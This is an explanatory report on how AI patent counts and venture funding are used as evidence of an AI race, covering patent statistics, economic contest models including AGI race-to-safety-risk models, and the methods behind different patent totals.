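# AI patents and venture funding as indicators of competition among firms and states

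## Patents, venture funding and the claims built on them

Patents and venture funding are two of the most widely quoted measures of activity in artificial intelligence (AI). Patent offices publish inventors' applications, and commercial databases record investments in young companies. Both measures have risen steeply, and journalists, officials and some economists cite the rise as evidence that firms and states are racing each other towards general AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The figures are hard to interpret mainly because they come from legal and financial procedures that nobody designed to measure a race.

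### How an invention becomes a patent

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, which may be a product or a process, generally for 20 years from filing. In return, the owner must describe the invention clearly enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, an invention must be new, be non-obvious to a skilled person and have some industrial use. Most patents cover improvements to things that already exist. Many countries exclude computer programs and mathematical methods from patent protection, while others are more permissive, so the same machine-learning work may be patentable in one country but not in another.

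Patents are also territorial, and no worldwide patent exists. A patent office's decisions hold only within its jurisdiction, which is usually a country but sometimes a group of countries with a joint office.

An applicant first files a description of the invention with a patent office. Many countries publish the application 18 months later, while some publish it only after the office has accepted it. Examiners compare the application with what was already public, then grant or refuse the patent. Many applications are never granted. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) gives typical American numbers: of about 104,000 applications filed in 1980, the US office had granted about 65,000 by the end of 1984. Success rates in the survey ranged from over 90 percent in France to 35 percent in Germany, so a grant was a much stronger signal in Germany.

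Because of the publication lag, the delay between filing and publication, someone who counts AI patents in December 2026 can see few applications first filed after about June 2025. The state news agency Xinhua, in *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), reported worldwide filing totals for 2025, since patent offices know how many applications they receive, but the breakdown by technology stopped at 2024. The top-ranked AI model can change in less time than one publication lag. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual statistical report on the field, noted that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of the performance rankings several times between early 2025 and March 2026.

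A company that wants protection in the United States, China and Europe has to file in all three, so a simple count of filings would count one invention three times. Statisticians therefore usually count patent families. A patent family consists of all patent documents, in any country, that cover one invention. An applicant who files abroad within 12 months of a first filing can claim the earlier date, and this recorded priority claim links the members of the family. The European Patent Office (EPO) maintains one type of family for applications with the same technical content and a looser type for those with similar content. It warns in *Patent families* that databases differ on which documents belong together.

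An international patent family is one published in two or more jurisdictions. Applicants must pay for fees, translation and a local agent with each extra filing, so analysts read an international family as a sign that the applicant expects value beyond the home market. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) counts only "foreign-oriented" families, a similar category that also includes single applications filed at a foreign office.

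Counting rules can also change partway through a data series. In 2017 the Chinese patent office stopped counting every application it received and began counting only those whose applicants had paid the fees. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025) warns in its notes that growth rates between 2016 and 2017 are therefore meaningless for China and, because China accounts for so many applications, for the world as well.

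### What a venture round records

Venture funding is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. In each funding round, the company and a group of investors agree on a price per share, and the company issues new shares at that price. Databases record the sum, the date and the participants if the parties disclose them.

A valuation is what a whole company would be worth at the price investors paid for their shares. If investors pay $100 million for a tenth of a company, its valuation is $1 billion after the round and $900 million before it, but the company has raised only $100 million. The valuation reflects what those investors expect the shares to be worth later, which may depend more on sales of a coding assistant than on general AI. It can also jump between two rounds while the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

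Venture databases do not record what a company spends on its own projects, however large. When Alphabet or Tencent builds a data centre out of its revenue, no shares change hands, so there is no funding round to record. If the same company buys shares in a start-up, the purchase does appear. Lynch puts worldwide private investment in AI in 2025 at $344.7 billion and corporate investment, which also includes deals such as acquisitions and public share offerings, at $581.7 billion. Neither total includes what the big technology companies spend in-house.

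### Effort, rivalry and nearness

People draw three conclusions from these figures and often conflate them. The first is that more resources are going into AI, the second is that competitors are putting more pressure on each other, and the third and boldest is that some firm or state is close to general AI.

If a country's AI patent filings double in three years, we can conclude that research effort has grown only if we assume that a given amount of research still yields about as many filings as before. That assumption would fail if applicants received a new subsidy, or if lawyers began labelling as AI what they used to label as software. Venture funding is a more direct measure of effort because money is itself a resource. But using it this way still assumes that recipients spend the money on AI and that the databases have not simply become better at finding deals.

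A claim that rivalry is intensifying also assumes that firms are spending more in response to one another. A rising total cannot show this, because firms may all be spending more for other reasons, such as better chips or customer demand. Patents are especially ambiguous on this point. WIPO lists cross-licensing, in which two companies agree to let each other use their inventions, among the uses of a patent portfolio. Two companies that each hold many patents may therefore be cooperating.

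Patents and funding cannot show that general AI is near unless one also knows how resources turn into capability and how much progress is still needed. Competitors can fight hard over advertising systems or driver assistance without any of them approaching general AI, and a national total does not identify which firm, if any, is ahead. The remaining distance also depends on the definition of general AI. Some definitions require the ability to do most economically valuable work, others the ability to solve any problem a human could, and others intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. Whether physical work counts makes a large difference. In April 2026 Lynch reported that leading models met or exceeded human performance in competition mathematics, while robots completed only 12 percent of real household tasks.

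Effort, rivalry and progress toward general AI can change independently. A state programme with no serious competitor could increase effort without increasing rivalry. A secretive laboratory that files no patents and funds itself could come close to general AI while barely appearing in the patent or venture funding data.

### The figures in use

Xinhua's April article, *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), reports on the same Stanford index that Lynch summarised. Its headline is accurate about volume, but further down the article also relays the finding that the United States produces more of the top models and the higher-impact patents. Xinhua's November story on record filings put China at 1.9 million applications in 2025 against 489,766 for the United States. Those figures cover every technology, from batteries to air-pollution control, so they don't justify applying that ratio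 to AI.

Chinese officials also use patent totals as evidence of quality. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state television, reported the patent office's view that the quality of the country's intellectual property had continued to improve in 2025, then gave the number of invention patents granted, 972,000. That total shows how many applications examiners accepted, but it does not measure how good the inventions are.

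American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, and Chinese to $12.4 billion. Lynch gives this as a 23.1-fold difference, the most quoted funding figure of 2026. The business news site Quartz called it a "massive private investment lead". Lynch and Quartz both add that the comparison understates Chinese spending, because much Chinese money comes through government guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment funds that seek returns while serving industrial policy.

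Quartz contrasted the investment gap with the gap in model scores, where the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 percentage points as of March 2026. If private investment were a good guide to how close each country is to the goal, a 23-fold lead should have produced a larger gap. Perhaps the ratio badly misstates the difference in effort, or money turns into capability at very different rates in the two countries, or the score gap understates the real one. American companies also say that Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones, but Quartz noted that the companies had released no evidence of how much of China's progress this explains. To the extent that they are right, funding in one country also helps a competitor in another, which national totals don't show.

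Economists modelling a race for general AI have used the same series. They cite rising research spending, AI patenting and investment in new AI businesses as the activity behind forecasts that general AI will arrive by about 2045, and as the sign of a race among companies such as Google, Facebook, Alibaba and Tencent. They grant that the visible contests are mostly over narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and they assume a race for general AI as a precaution because the prize would be so large. That is a reasonable way to set up a model, but it means the patent and investment trends are evidence only of effort, not of a race for general AI.

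### What patent counts can and cannot measure

Griliches's survey remains the classic treatment of the problem. He described patent statistics, in a field with little data, as "a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity". The OECD (2009) later published a manual on what patent statistics can and cannot be used for, and three decades after the survey, *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) still called their uses and limitations a core issue.

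Economists had hoped that patents would measure the output of invention. Jacob Schmookler, who pioneered this work in the 1950s, found little correlation between total patenting and productivity, and settled for treating patents as an index of inventive activity, which is closer to an input. Griliches set out the relationship in a simple model. Let *R* be research spending, *K* the new economically valuable knowledge that nobody can observe directly, and *P* the number of patents:

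*K* = *R* + *u*

*P* = *aK* + *v* = *aR* + *au* + *v*

Here *u* stands for luck and changes in research efficiency, *a* for the rate at which knowledge turns into patents, and *v* for everything else that affects patenting. A rise in *P* may come from more research, more fruitful research, a greater readiness to patent, or *v*. The model treats *v* as random noise, but a filing subsidy or a change in patent office procedure is not random and can push the count in the same direction for years, even if research does not change.

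Griliches reported that differences in research spending typically accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in patent numbers between American firms, but about 30 percent of the variation within the same firms over time. Claims about a surge or a race concern change over time, so they rest on the weaker relationship. The stronger relationship does not carry over easily to comparisons between China and the United States, because applicants there face different patent offices, fees and incentives.

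The value of patents is also extremely uneven. In a 1957 survey of American patent holders, among patents in use that had produced a gain, the mean gain was $577,000 and the median about $25,000. Research on European renewal fees, which owners must pay to keep a patent in force, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of patents accounted for half of the total value of patent rights. Even large samples may not average out such differences. The economist F. M. Scherer fitted a curve to the 1957 data that implied a distribution with no finite mean, in which case the average may never stabilize, even in very large samples.

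The way patents are classified can also make counts misleading. An official American table once appeared to show Japan patenting rapidly in aircraft when it had only a rudimentary aircraft industry. The compilers had assigned engine patents to both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese engines were for cars. "AI" is a looser category than "engine", so this kind of mistake is easier to make with AI patents.

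The best-known case in the survey is the fall in US patent grants in the 1970s, which Griliches called "nothing more than a bureaucratic mirage". He showed that total applications had stayed roughly flat, although commentators suspected that inventive opportunities were running out or that America had lost its edge. The patent office had lost examiners, and in 1979 it lacked the budget to print patents it had already approved. China may have supplied a recent parallel. The 972,000 invention patents that CGTN reported were 7 percent fewer than in 2024, and National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) tentatively links the fall to a crackdown on irregular applications.

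American inventors filed about as many patent applications in the 1980s as in the 1960s, although research spending had grown a great deal. Griliches thought the most likely explanation was that the number of patents per unit of invention had fallen. That ratio could also rise, in which case growing AI patent counts would overstate the growth in invention.

Griliches still thought patent counts could stand in for detailed research figures where those are missing, provided that nobody read too much into even sizable differences, especially over time. That supports cautious claims about research effort. His survey offers much less on rivalry, because it expressly leaves out the theory of patent races. But he did suggest looking at how a firm's patents are spread across technical fields, as well as their number, to see where it stands relative to other firms and help identify its competitors.

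## Economic models: how rivalry shows in spending

Economists have been modelling patent races since the 1970s, along with other competitions in which several parties spend and only one wins. They take the degree of rivalry as known and calculate how much the rivals will spend. Anyone who cites a funding total as proof of a race has to infer rivalry from spending, which is much harder.

### A contest for one prize

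The usual starting point is a contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose that *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets a refund, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. A rival that spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* expects a profit of

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

One more unit of spending raises expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² and costs 1, so the rival stops where the two are equal. If the rivals are all alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

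spending per rival = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Each rival's expected profit is then *V*/*n*². If two rivals value the prize differently, the same stopping condition applies to each, so their spending is proportional to their valuations. For example, if the prize is worth 100 to one rival and 25 to the other, the first spends 16 and the second spends 4.

| Rivals | Value of the prize | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
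|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Five, equal | 100 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| Two, equal | 160 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Two, equal | 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Two, unequal | 100 and 25 | 16 and 4 | 20 | 64 and 1 |
| Two, equal | 62.5 | 15.6 | 31.3 | 15.6 |

Total spending of 80 can come from five rivals competing for a prize of 100, or from two competing for a prize of 160. A closer contest also raises spending. In each of the last two rows, the valuations add up to 125, but the evenly matched pair spends over 50% more than the lopsided one. The total alone therefore does not show whether a rise in spending came from a bigger prize, more rivals or a closer contest.

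In this contest, a lone contestant would spend almost nothing, so in some sense rivalry causes all the spending. Real research also produces things that customers want, and a company without competitors would still pay for some of it. Customer demand is therefore a fourth reason for spending to rise.

Total spending is informative about rivalry if the value of the prize is known. Economists call the fraction of that value the rivals spend rent dissipation. In the classic Tullock contest, where each unit of effort costs the same, two rivals together spend half the prize's value and five spend four-fifths. But the fraction isolates rivalry only under certain assumptions. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that it is independent of the prize in the classic contest. If costs instead rise with the square of effort, as in an example from that paper, the fraction grows with the prize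 and can exceed 100 percent. Rising unit costs seem plausible in AI, where developers bid for the same scarce researchers and chips.

Total spending also depends on whether rivals move at the same time or in turn. When they move at the same time, it takes ten of them to spend 90 percent of what the prize is worth. In the model in *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), rivals move in turn, and a few are enough to spend almost the prize's full value. High spending relative to the prize is therefore weak evidence that there are many rivals.

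### Patent races

Patent race models include time, which the Tullock contest leaves out. Each firm's research gives it some chance of success at every moment, more spending raises that chance, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, list Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980) among the early models relating market structure to the speed of research. The two models make different predictions about what an individual firm does when more rivals enter.

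Loury assumed that each firm pays for its research once, at the start. An extra rival makes each firm less likely to recover that money, so each spends less. Lee and Wilde assumed that firms pay as they go and stop as soon as anyone succeeds. An extra rival then ends the race sooner, so each firm spends more, because a high rate of spending costs less in total and slow research is more likely to come too late.

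A numerical example shows how much the results depend on when firms pay. Suppose the prize is worth 100, firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a firm's yearly rate of success is one-tenth of the square root of its spending. If firms pay at the start, each spends about 12.3 when there are two firms and 7.6 when there are five. If they pay as they go, each spends at a yearly rate of about 12.9 when there are two and 20 when there are five, and the average length of the race falls from about 17 months with two firms to about 5 with five.

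In both versions of this example, total industry spending rises with the number of firms. Spending per firm, which looks like the natural measure of pressure on each competitor, rises in one version and falls in the other. AI developers make both kinds of payment. A new data centre resembles Loury's up-front commitment, while salaries and rented computing power are closer to Lee and Wilde's running costs, so theory doesn't establish whether spending per developer should rise or fall as the number of developers grows.

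In Harris and Vickers's (1987) model, firms see each other's progress and adjust to it. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. A follower that is far behind has little to gain from effort, and a leader with no one close behind can reduce its own. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) examines this discouragement effect in contests with several battles and proves that expected total spending stays below the value of the prize. Because of the discouragement effect, total spending could fall even as a leader pulls away and gets closer to the prize.

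In the best-known attempt to fit a theory of this kind to data, Aghion and colleagues (2005) compared competition with innovation across British industries. They found an inverted U, with innovation highest at intermediate levels of competition, and explained it with two opposing effects. Tougher competition cuts the profit firms earn while they are level with each other, so they innovate to get ahead. But it also cuts the reward for catching up, so a firm that has fallen behind tries less. More competition can therefore go with either more innovation or less, depending on how competitive the industry already is. The study measured innovation by patents weighted by citations, so the finding depends on patents tracking innovation.

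### Models of a race for general AI

The economists who assumed, as a precaution, that there would be a race for general AI modelled it as a contest that might have no winner. A team that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* succeeds with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the best chance its technology allows and *b* reflects the difficulty of the research. Each team maximises its chance of winning, provided only that it does not make an expected loss.

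Only the best-placed team enters. With a prize of 100, a cost of 1 per unit of effort and a *b* of 10 for both teams, a team with an *a* of 0.6 spends 50 and a team with an *a* of 0.5 spends nothing. Two equal rivals in the Tullock contest also spend 50 in total.

The economists concluded that few teams would compete, which they found mildly reassuring. But the result depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, it spends about 8 and the weaker team about 32. The model can also include a second prize, such as a commercially valuable system that falls short of general AI. Adding one raises spending even if general AI is no more achievable than before. This seems to be the model's most useful lesson for interpreting AI investment, since such systems already earn money.

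*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a model without money, in which teams compete by taking risks. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

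If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here *μ* is the importance of skill in winning the race, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, halving the enmity to 0.5 removes the risk. A high *μ* also lowers the risk, because a team gains little by cutting corners when skill decides the race.

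Information about teams' progress usually increases the risk. For two teams with *μ* at 2 and enmity (*e*) at 1, the formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak compensates by taking risks, and with full information the leader also takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and *μ* are both low.

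Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the result to the earlier model's extreme assumption that the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. They assumed instead that a lead only improves the odds, and found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, the reduced competition between rivals who discover they are far apart outweighs the harder racing between those who discover they are close. Their version looks more realistic, because progress in AI depends on a good deal of luck as well as computing power and algorithms.

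Fudenberg and Koh studied a different kind of information, which is whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped developing its technology. In their model, two firms push their technology forward, and each advance of the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. If stopping is visible at once, neither firm goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and do the same. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever. Visibility therefore helps in this model. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the teams in their model choose their safety levels only once and so can't respond to each other's choices.

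One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples also shows how hard it is to separate motives. Profits grow at a rate *β* as a firm's own technology advances, and *γ* measures how much a lead shifts the firm's share of the market. The firms will advance no further than the point where the disaster risk reaches *β* + *γ*/2. A *β* of 0.3 with strong rivalry (*γ* = 1) therefore gives the same limit as a *β* of 0.8 with no rivalry (*γ* = 0).

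In two newer models, developers divide resources between speed and other uses. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed, so rivalry can intensify while total spending stays flat. They also found that above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same logic. Because all rivals would share the harm from a failure, that harm cancels out of each one's calculation and leaves the fear of coming second. Heavy spending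 is therefore poor evidence that the spenders expect a good outcome.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the speed comes from competition. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab will slow down only if another month of delay reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by more than a certain hurdle. For *N* competing labs the hurdle is

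*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. If one rule bound all the labs, the hurdle would be just *r*. In Gan's baseline of three labs, that is 0.25 percent a month, against 8.3 percent when they race, and 7.5 points of the 8.3 come from the contest for the prize. The racing labs finish in 18 months and the labs under a common rule in 69.

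These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate how hard real labs are racing. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose *κ* to produce that figure. This fixes only the product of *κ* and *π*. A contest that rewards a head start more can produce the same research share as one with a larger prize, so even an outsider who could see inside the labs' data centres could not tell the two apart from that share alone.

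The effect of the number of labs is uncertain here as well. In the baseline, each lab uses 11 percent of its computing power for research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. But the baseline assumes that extra labs do not add to the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each lab instead carries a fixed hazard of its own, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then declines.

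### Whether talk of a race can cause one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that the language of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. They worried that governments and companies that believe in a race will act on that belief and so create one. They granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition for researchers and China's announced goal of global leadership.

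The Tullock contest helps to show what such talk would have to change to start a race. If lobbyists persuade the stronger of the unequal rivals, who spend 16 and 4, that its opponent is about to spend 25, it will raise its own spending to 25. The weaker rival's best response is then to spend nothing, which ends the race. If the weaker rival instead comes to believe that the prize is worth 100 to it as well, both spend 25 and the total rises from 20 to 50. In this model, exaggerating a competitor's strength is less likely to start a two-sided race than convincing both sides that general AI will decide who dominates the world.

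In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The article also notes that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. The latest Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring paths towards AGI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it.

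Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it extends the 2018 warning rather than independently confirming it. The article gives fairly strong evidence that the Chinese state is not racing for general AI, but its evidence that American talk has changed Chinese behaviour is thin. That evidence is mainly one participant's remark at a meeting in Shanghai that Washington's language of global dominance made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that the existing race for general AI is mostly between American companies. If that is right, comparing national totals is poorly suited to detecting the race.

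Supporters of racing argue that China will pursue general AI once it understands the stakes, whatever Americans say. They see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how uncertain the technology is. Under some combinations of these factors, pausing is in a state's own interest.

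In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from advancing, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In that case, if firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to states. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is most persuasive in the high-risk case, where talk that erodes trust could lead two sides that would have stopped to keep racing.

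### Patterns that would separate rivalry from a larger prize

Expected profit is one of the more promising ways to tell whether spending is rising because the prize has grown or because more rivals have entered. In the Tullock contest, doubling the prize for two rivals doubles each one's expected profit from 25 to 50, whereas going from two rivals to five with the original prize cuts it from 25 to 4. If the prize were growing, companies' valuations should rise along with their spending. If new entrants were the main cause, total spending should rise while each existing competitor's expected profit falls. Valuations are an imperfect measure of expected profit because they also reflect the company's other products and investors' mistakes.

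The number of competitors and how much each spends also help explain a rise in total spending, but only if spending per firm falls. In that case, new entry is a more likely cause than a bigger prize. If spending per firm also rises, the cause could be a bigger prize or a race of the kind Lee and Wilde described. Records of how funding is concentrated among start-ups can provide some of this evidence.

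The timing of spending could be more revealing. A bigger prize should raise spending by every company that could win it, including those with no close competitor. If rivalry is the cause, companies should spend more when the capability gap between them narrows and less when it widens. A rival's breakthrough is a poor test because it also raises the expected prize by showing everyone that the technology works better than they thought. A setback that affects only one company, such as a lost lawsuit or the departure of its best researchers, is a better test. If the other companies' spending then changes although their own technology and customers have not, they were probably responding to their rival. Patent filings are poorly suited to this test because they are published after an 18-month lag.

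The models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest examining how developers divide their resources. As competition increases, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would move them from safety work or customer services to research on stronger models. A larger prize could cause the same shift, so the split is most informative about competition when it changes after a rival enters or catches up. Venture databases record funding before a company divides it, and patent counts do not show what share of a laboratory's resources went into the patented work.

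## Patent records: how many AI patents, and whose

Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI patents, according to Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Patents in the United States and China*. Each organisation that publishes a total therefore decides for itself which patents are about AI. It also chooses whether to count applications, grants or patent families. Published worldwide totals for 2025 range from 107,279 to more than 435,000.

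### Picking out the AI patents

Patent examiners label each application with codes for the technologies it involves. In the Cooperative Patent Classification, which many patent offices use, G06N 20 covers machine learning and G06N 3 covers "computing arrangements based on biological models", which mostly means neural networks. A search by code is easy to repeat and does not depend on how applicants word their claims.

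But such a search can miss inventions that apply AI in other fields. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the full report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that Lynch summarised, shows that Denmark's AI patents cluster under energy and wind-power codes, while American and Chinese ones cluster under computing codes. A search of only the computing codes could therefore miss much of the Danish work. Adding more codes, however, brings in patents that don't involve AI. *Inventing AI* (2026), a report from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, names information retrieval as a main area of Alibaba's and Baidu's AI patents, but that code also covers ordinary databases.

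Keyword searches can find AI patents in any field. IFI CLAIMS combined keywords with classification codes to identify patents on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and on agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But keyword searches also pick up patents that mention AI only in passing, and changes in fashionable vocabulary affect their results.

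WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) sorted generative AI patents into types of model by their titles, abstracts and claims. For 2025 it counted over 14,100 patent families under large language models and 557 under autoregressive models, which produce their output piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before. All large language models work this way, so the autoregressive category should include every one of them. WIPO attributes the discrepancy to applicants now preferring the newer term, "large language model". The same habit could inflate a count of AI patents as a whole.

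A third method is to train a program on examples. In 2023 the US patent office released its AI Patent Dataset, which covers about 15.4 million patents and published applications. The office's researchers labelled a sample by hand, made up of AI patents from eight areas, such as vision, speech and planning, and patents unrelated to AI. They then trained a neural network on the sample and used it to label the rest.

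The network's accuracy of about 87 percent is a poor guide to its performance because most of the test patents were not about AI. If 80 percent of a sample is not AI, a program that always answers "not AI" is right 80 percent of the time. Fang and colleagues also report precision and recall, which are more useful. Precision, the share of flagged patents that are about AI, was 40.5 percent. Recall, the share of AI patents that the network flagged, was 37.5 percent. At those rates, the network would find 375 of every 1,000 AI patents and wrongly flag about 550 others. The total of about 925 would be nearly right, although most of the patents in it would not be about AI. A dataset like this might therefore give a passable national total but rank companies badly.

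Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same hand-labelled examples and tested it on the 20 percent they had held back. Precision rose to 97.0 percent and recall to 91.3 percent. The patents that only the new program flagged also had closer citation links to the patents both programs flagged than those that only the old program flagged, which suggests that the new program is better at recognising AI.

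These scores may still overstate the new program's accuracy. It inherits any mistakes in the patent office's labels, and its precision, the share of flagged patents that are really about AI, depends on how common AI patents are in the collection. If half the test patents were about AI, the published scores would mean that the program wrongly flagged about 2.8 percent of the others. In a collection where only a tenth of the patents are about AI, the same error rates would lower precision to about 78 percent, and the program would overstate the total by about 17 percent. The results for China are also uncertain because the program read English versions of the abstracts and claims, and its results there were checked indirectly, using citations and vocabulary.

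Fang and colleagues also arrive at a very broad concept of AI. By their count, AI patents made up about a fifth of all patents granted in each country in 2023. According to Xinhua, all of computer technology accounted for only 13 percent of the patent applications published worldwide in 2024. These percentages cover different countries and different stages of the patent process, but their concept of AI evidently includes much outside computing.

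Stanford HAI's examples of AI patents are a method for allocating computing resources in a cluster, a system that maps where natural hazards threaten infrastructure, and a headset display that reconstructs the wearer's view from outside cameras. All three use machine learning, and none is an attempt at general AI.

### Why the totals disagree

The main counts use different methods. Fang and colleagues cover only the American and Chinese patent offices, while the other figures are worldwide. IFI CLAIMS gave its total for grants in a press release, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026).

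| Source | What it counts | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Grants, US and Chinese offices | 2023 | 231,499 |
| Stanford HAI | Grants, worldwide | 2024 | 131,121 |
| IFI CLAIMS | Grants, worldwide | 2025 | 107,279 |
| IFI CLAIMS | Applications, worldwide | 2025 | 209,518 |
| WIPO | Families published, worldwide | 2025 | over 435,000 |

All three sources describe rapid growth in AI patenting over the past decade. IFI CLAIMS reports that worldwide AI grants rose 83 percent in the three years to 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that they rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. Growth rates are only meaningful within a single series, because combining the three sources' totals for grants would wrongly show AI patenting falling by more than half in two years.

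Stanford HAI reports that AI patent grants grew 8.2 percent between 2023 and 2024, which implies about 121,000 grants worldwide in 2023. Fang and colleagues find nearly twice as many that year in just two countries. Both count grants, so the gap probably comes mostly from how they define an AI patent.

The gap between WIPO and IFI CLAIMS is odder, because WIPO took its data from IFI CLAIMS and the analytics firm EconSight. A family can contain several applications, so a count of families should be smaller, but WIPO's count of AI families is more than double IFI CLAIMS's count of AI applications. For generative AI, WIPO has the smaller count, with 37,808 families, or 8.7 percent of its AI total. Generative AI makes up 23 percent of the IFI CLAIMS total, or about 48,000 applications. The two organisations must define AI very differently, though timing may also have reduced the IFI CLAIMS total.

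### The surge in generative AI patents

WIPO presents its *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) as a continuation of its 2024 report, which covered the ten years to 2023. The number of generative AI patent families published each year rose about 35 percent, from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024, then roughly doubled to 37,808 in 2025. Patent offices published more of these families in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous ten years combined.

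The technology in the patents also changed. In 2023 the largest category was the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. WIPO counted 2,370 patent families for these networks and 881 for large language models. By 2025 adversarial networks had grown to 5,245 families and language models to more than 14,100. Language models account for over half of the overall increase. Some of their rise will be a change of wording, but the older label for such models was never common enough to explain a sixteenfold increase.

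Patent families for software and code generation rose from 339 to 1,616 in the same two years. The speech, voice and music category shrank in 2024 before recovering, even though companies were busy releasing voice products at the time. WIPO suspects that classification caused the drop, since newer voice systems run on general language models and their patents may be counted under text. Small movements between categories are therefore poor evidence of where companies are putting their effort.

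Only about 9 percent of generative AI patent families in 2025 were international, so most of the surge consists of inventions that applicants have so far protected in a single jurisdiction.

### The largest owners

A telecommunications and investment group tops WIPO's ranking of generative AI patent owners, an insurer is third and an electricity company is sixth.

| Owner | Published 2014–2023 | Published 2024–2025 | Total |
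|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | 7 | 2,978 | 2,985 |
| Tencent (China) | 2,074 | 628 | 2,702 |
| Ping An Insurance (China) | 1,564 | 676 | 2,240 |
| Baidu (China) | 1,234 | 668 | 1,902 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 607 | 789 | 1,396 |
| State Grid (China) | 291 | 853 | 1,144 |
| Alphabet (US) | 443 | 640 | 1,083 |
| Zhejiang University (China) | 320 | 583 | 903 |
| Microsoft (US) | 377 | 488 | 865 |
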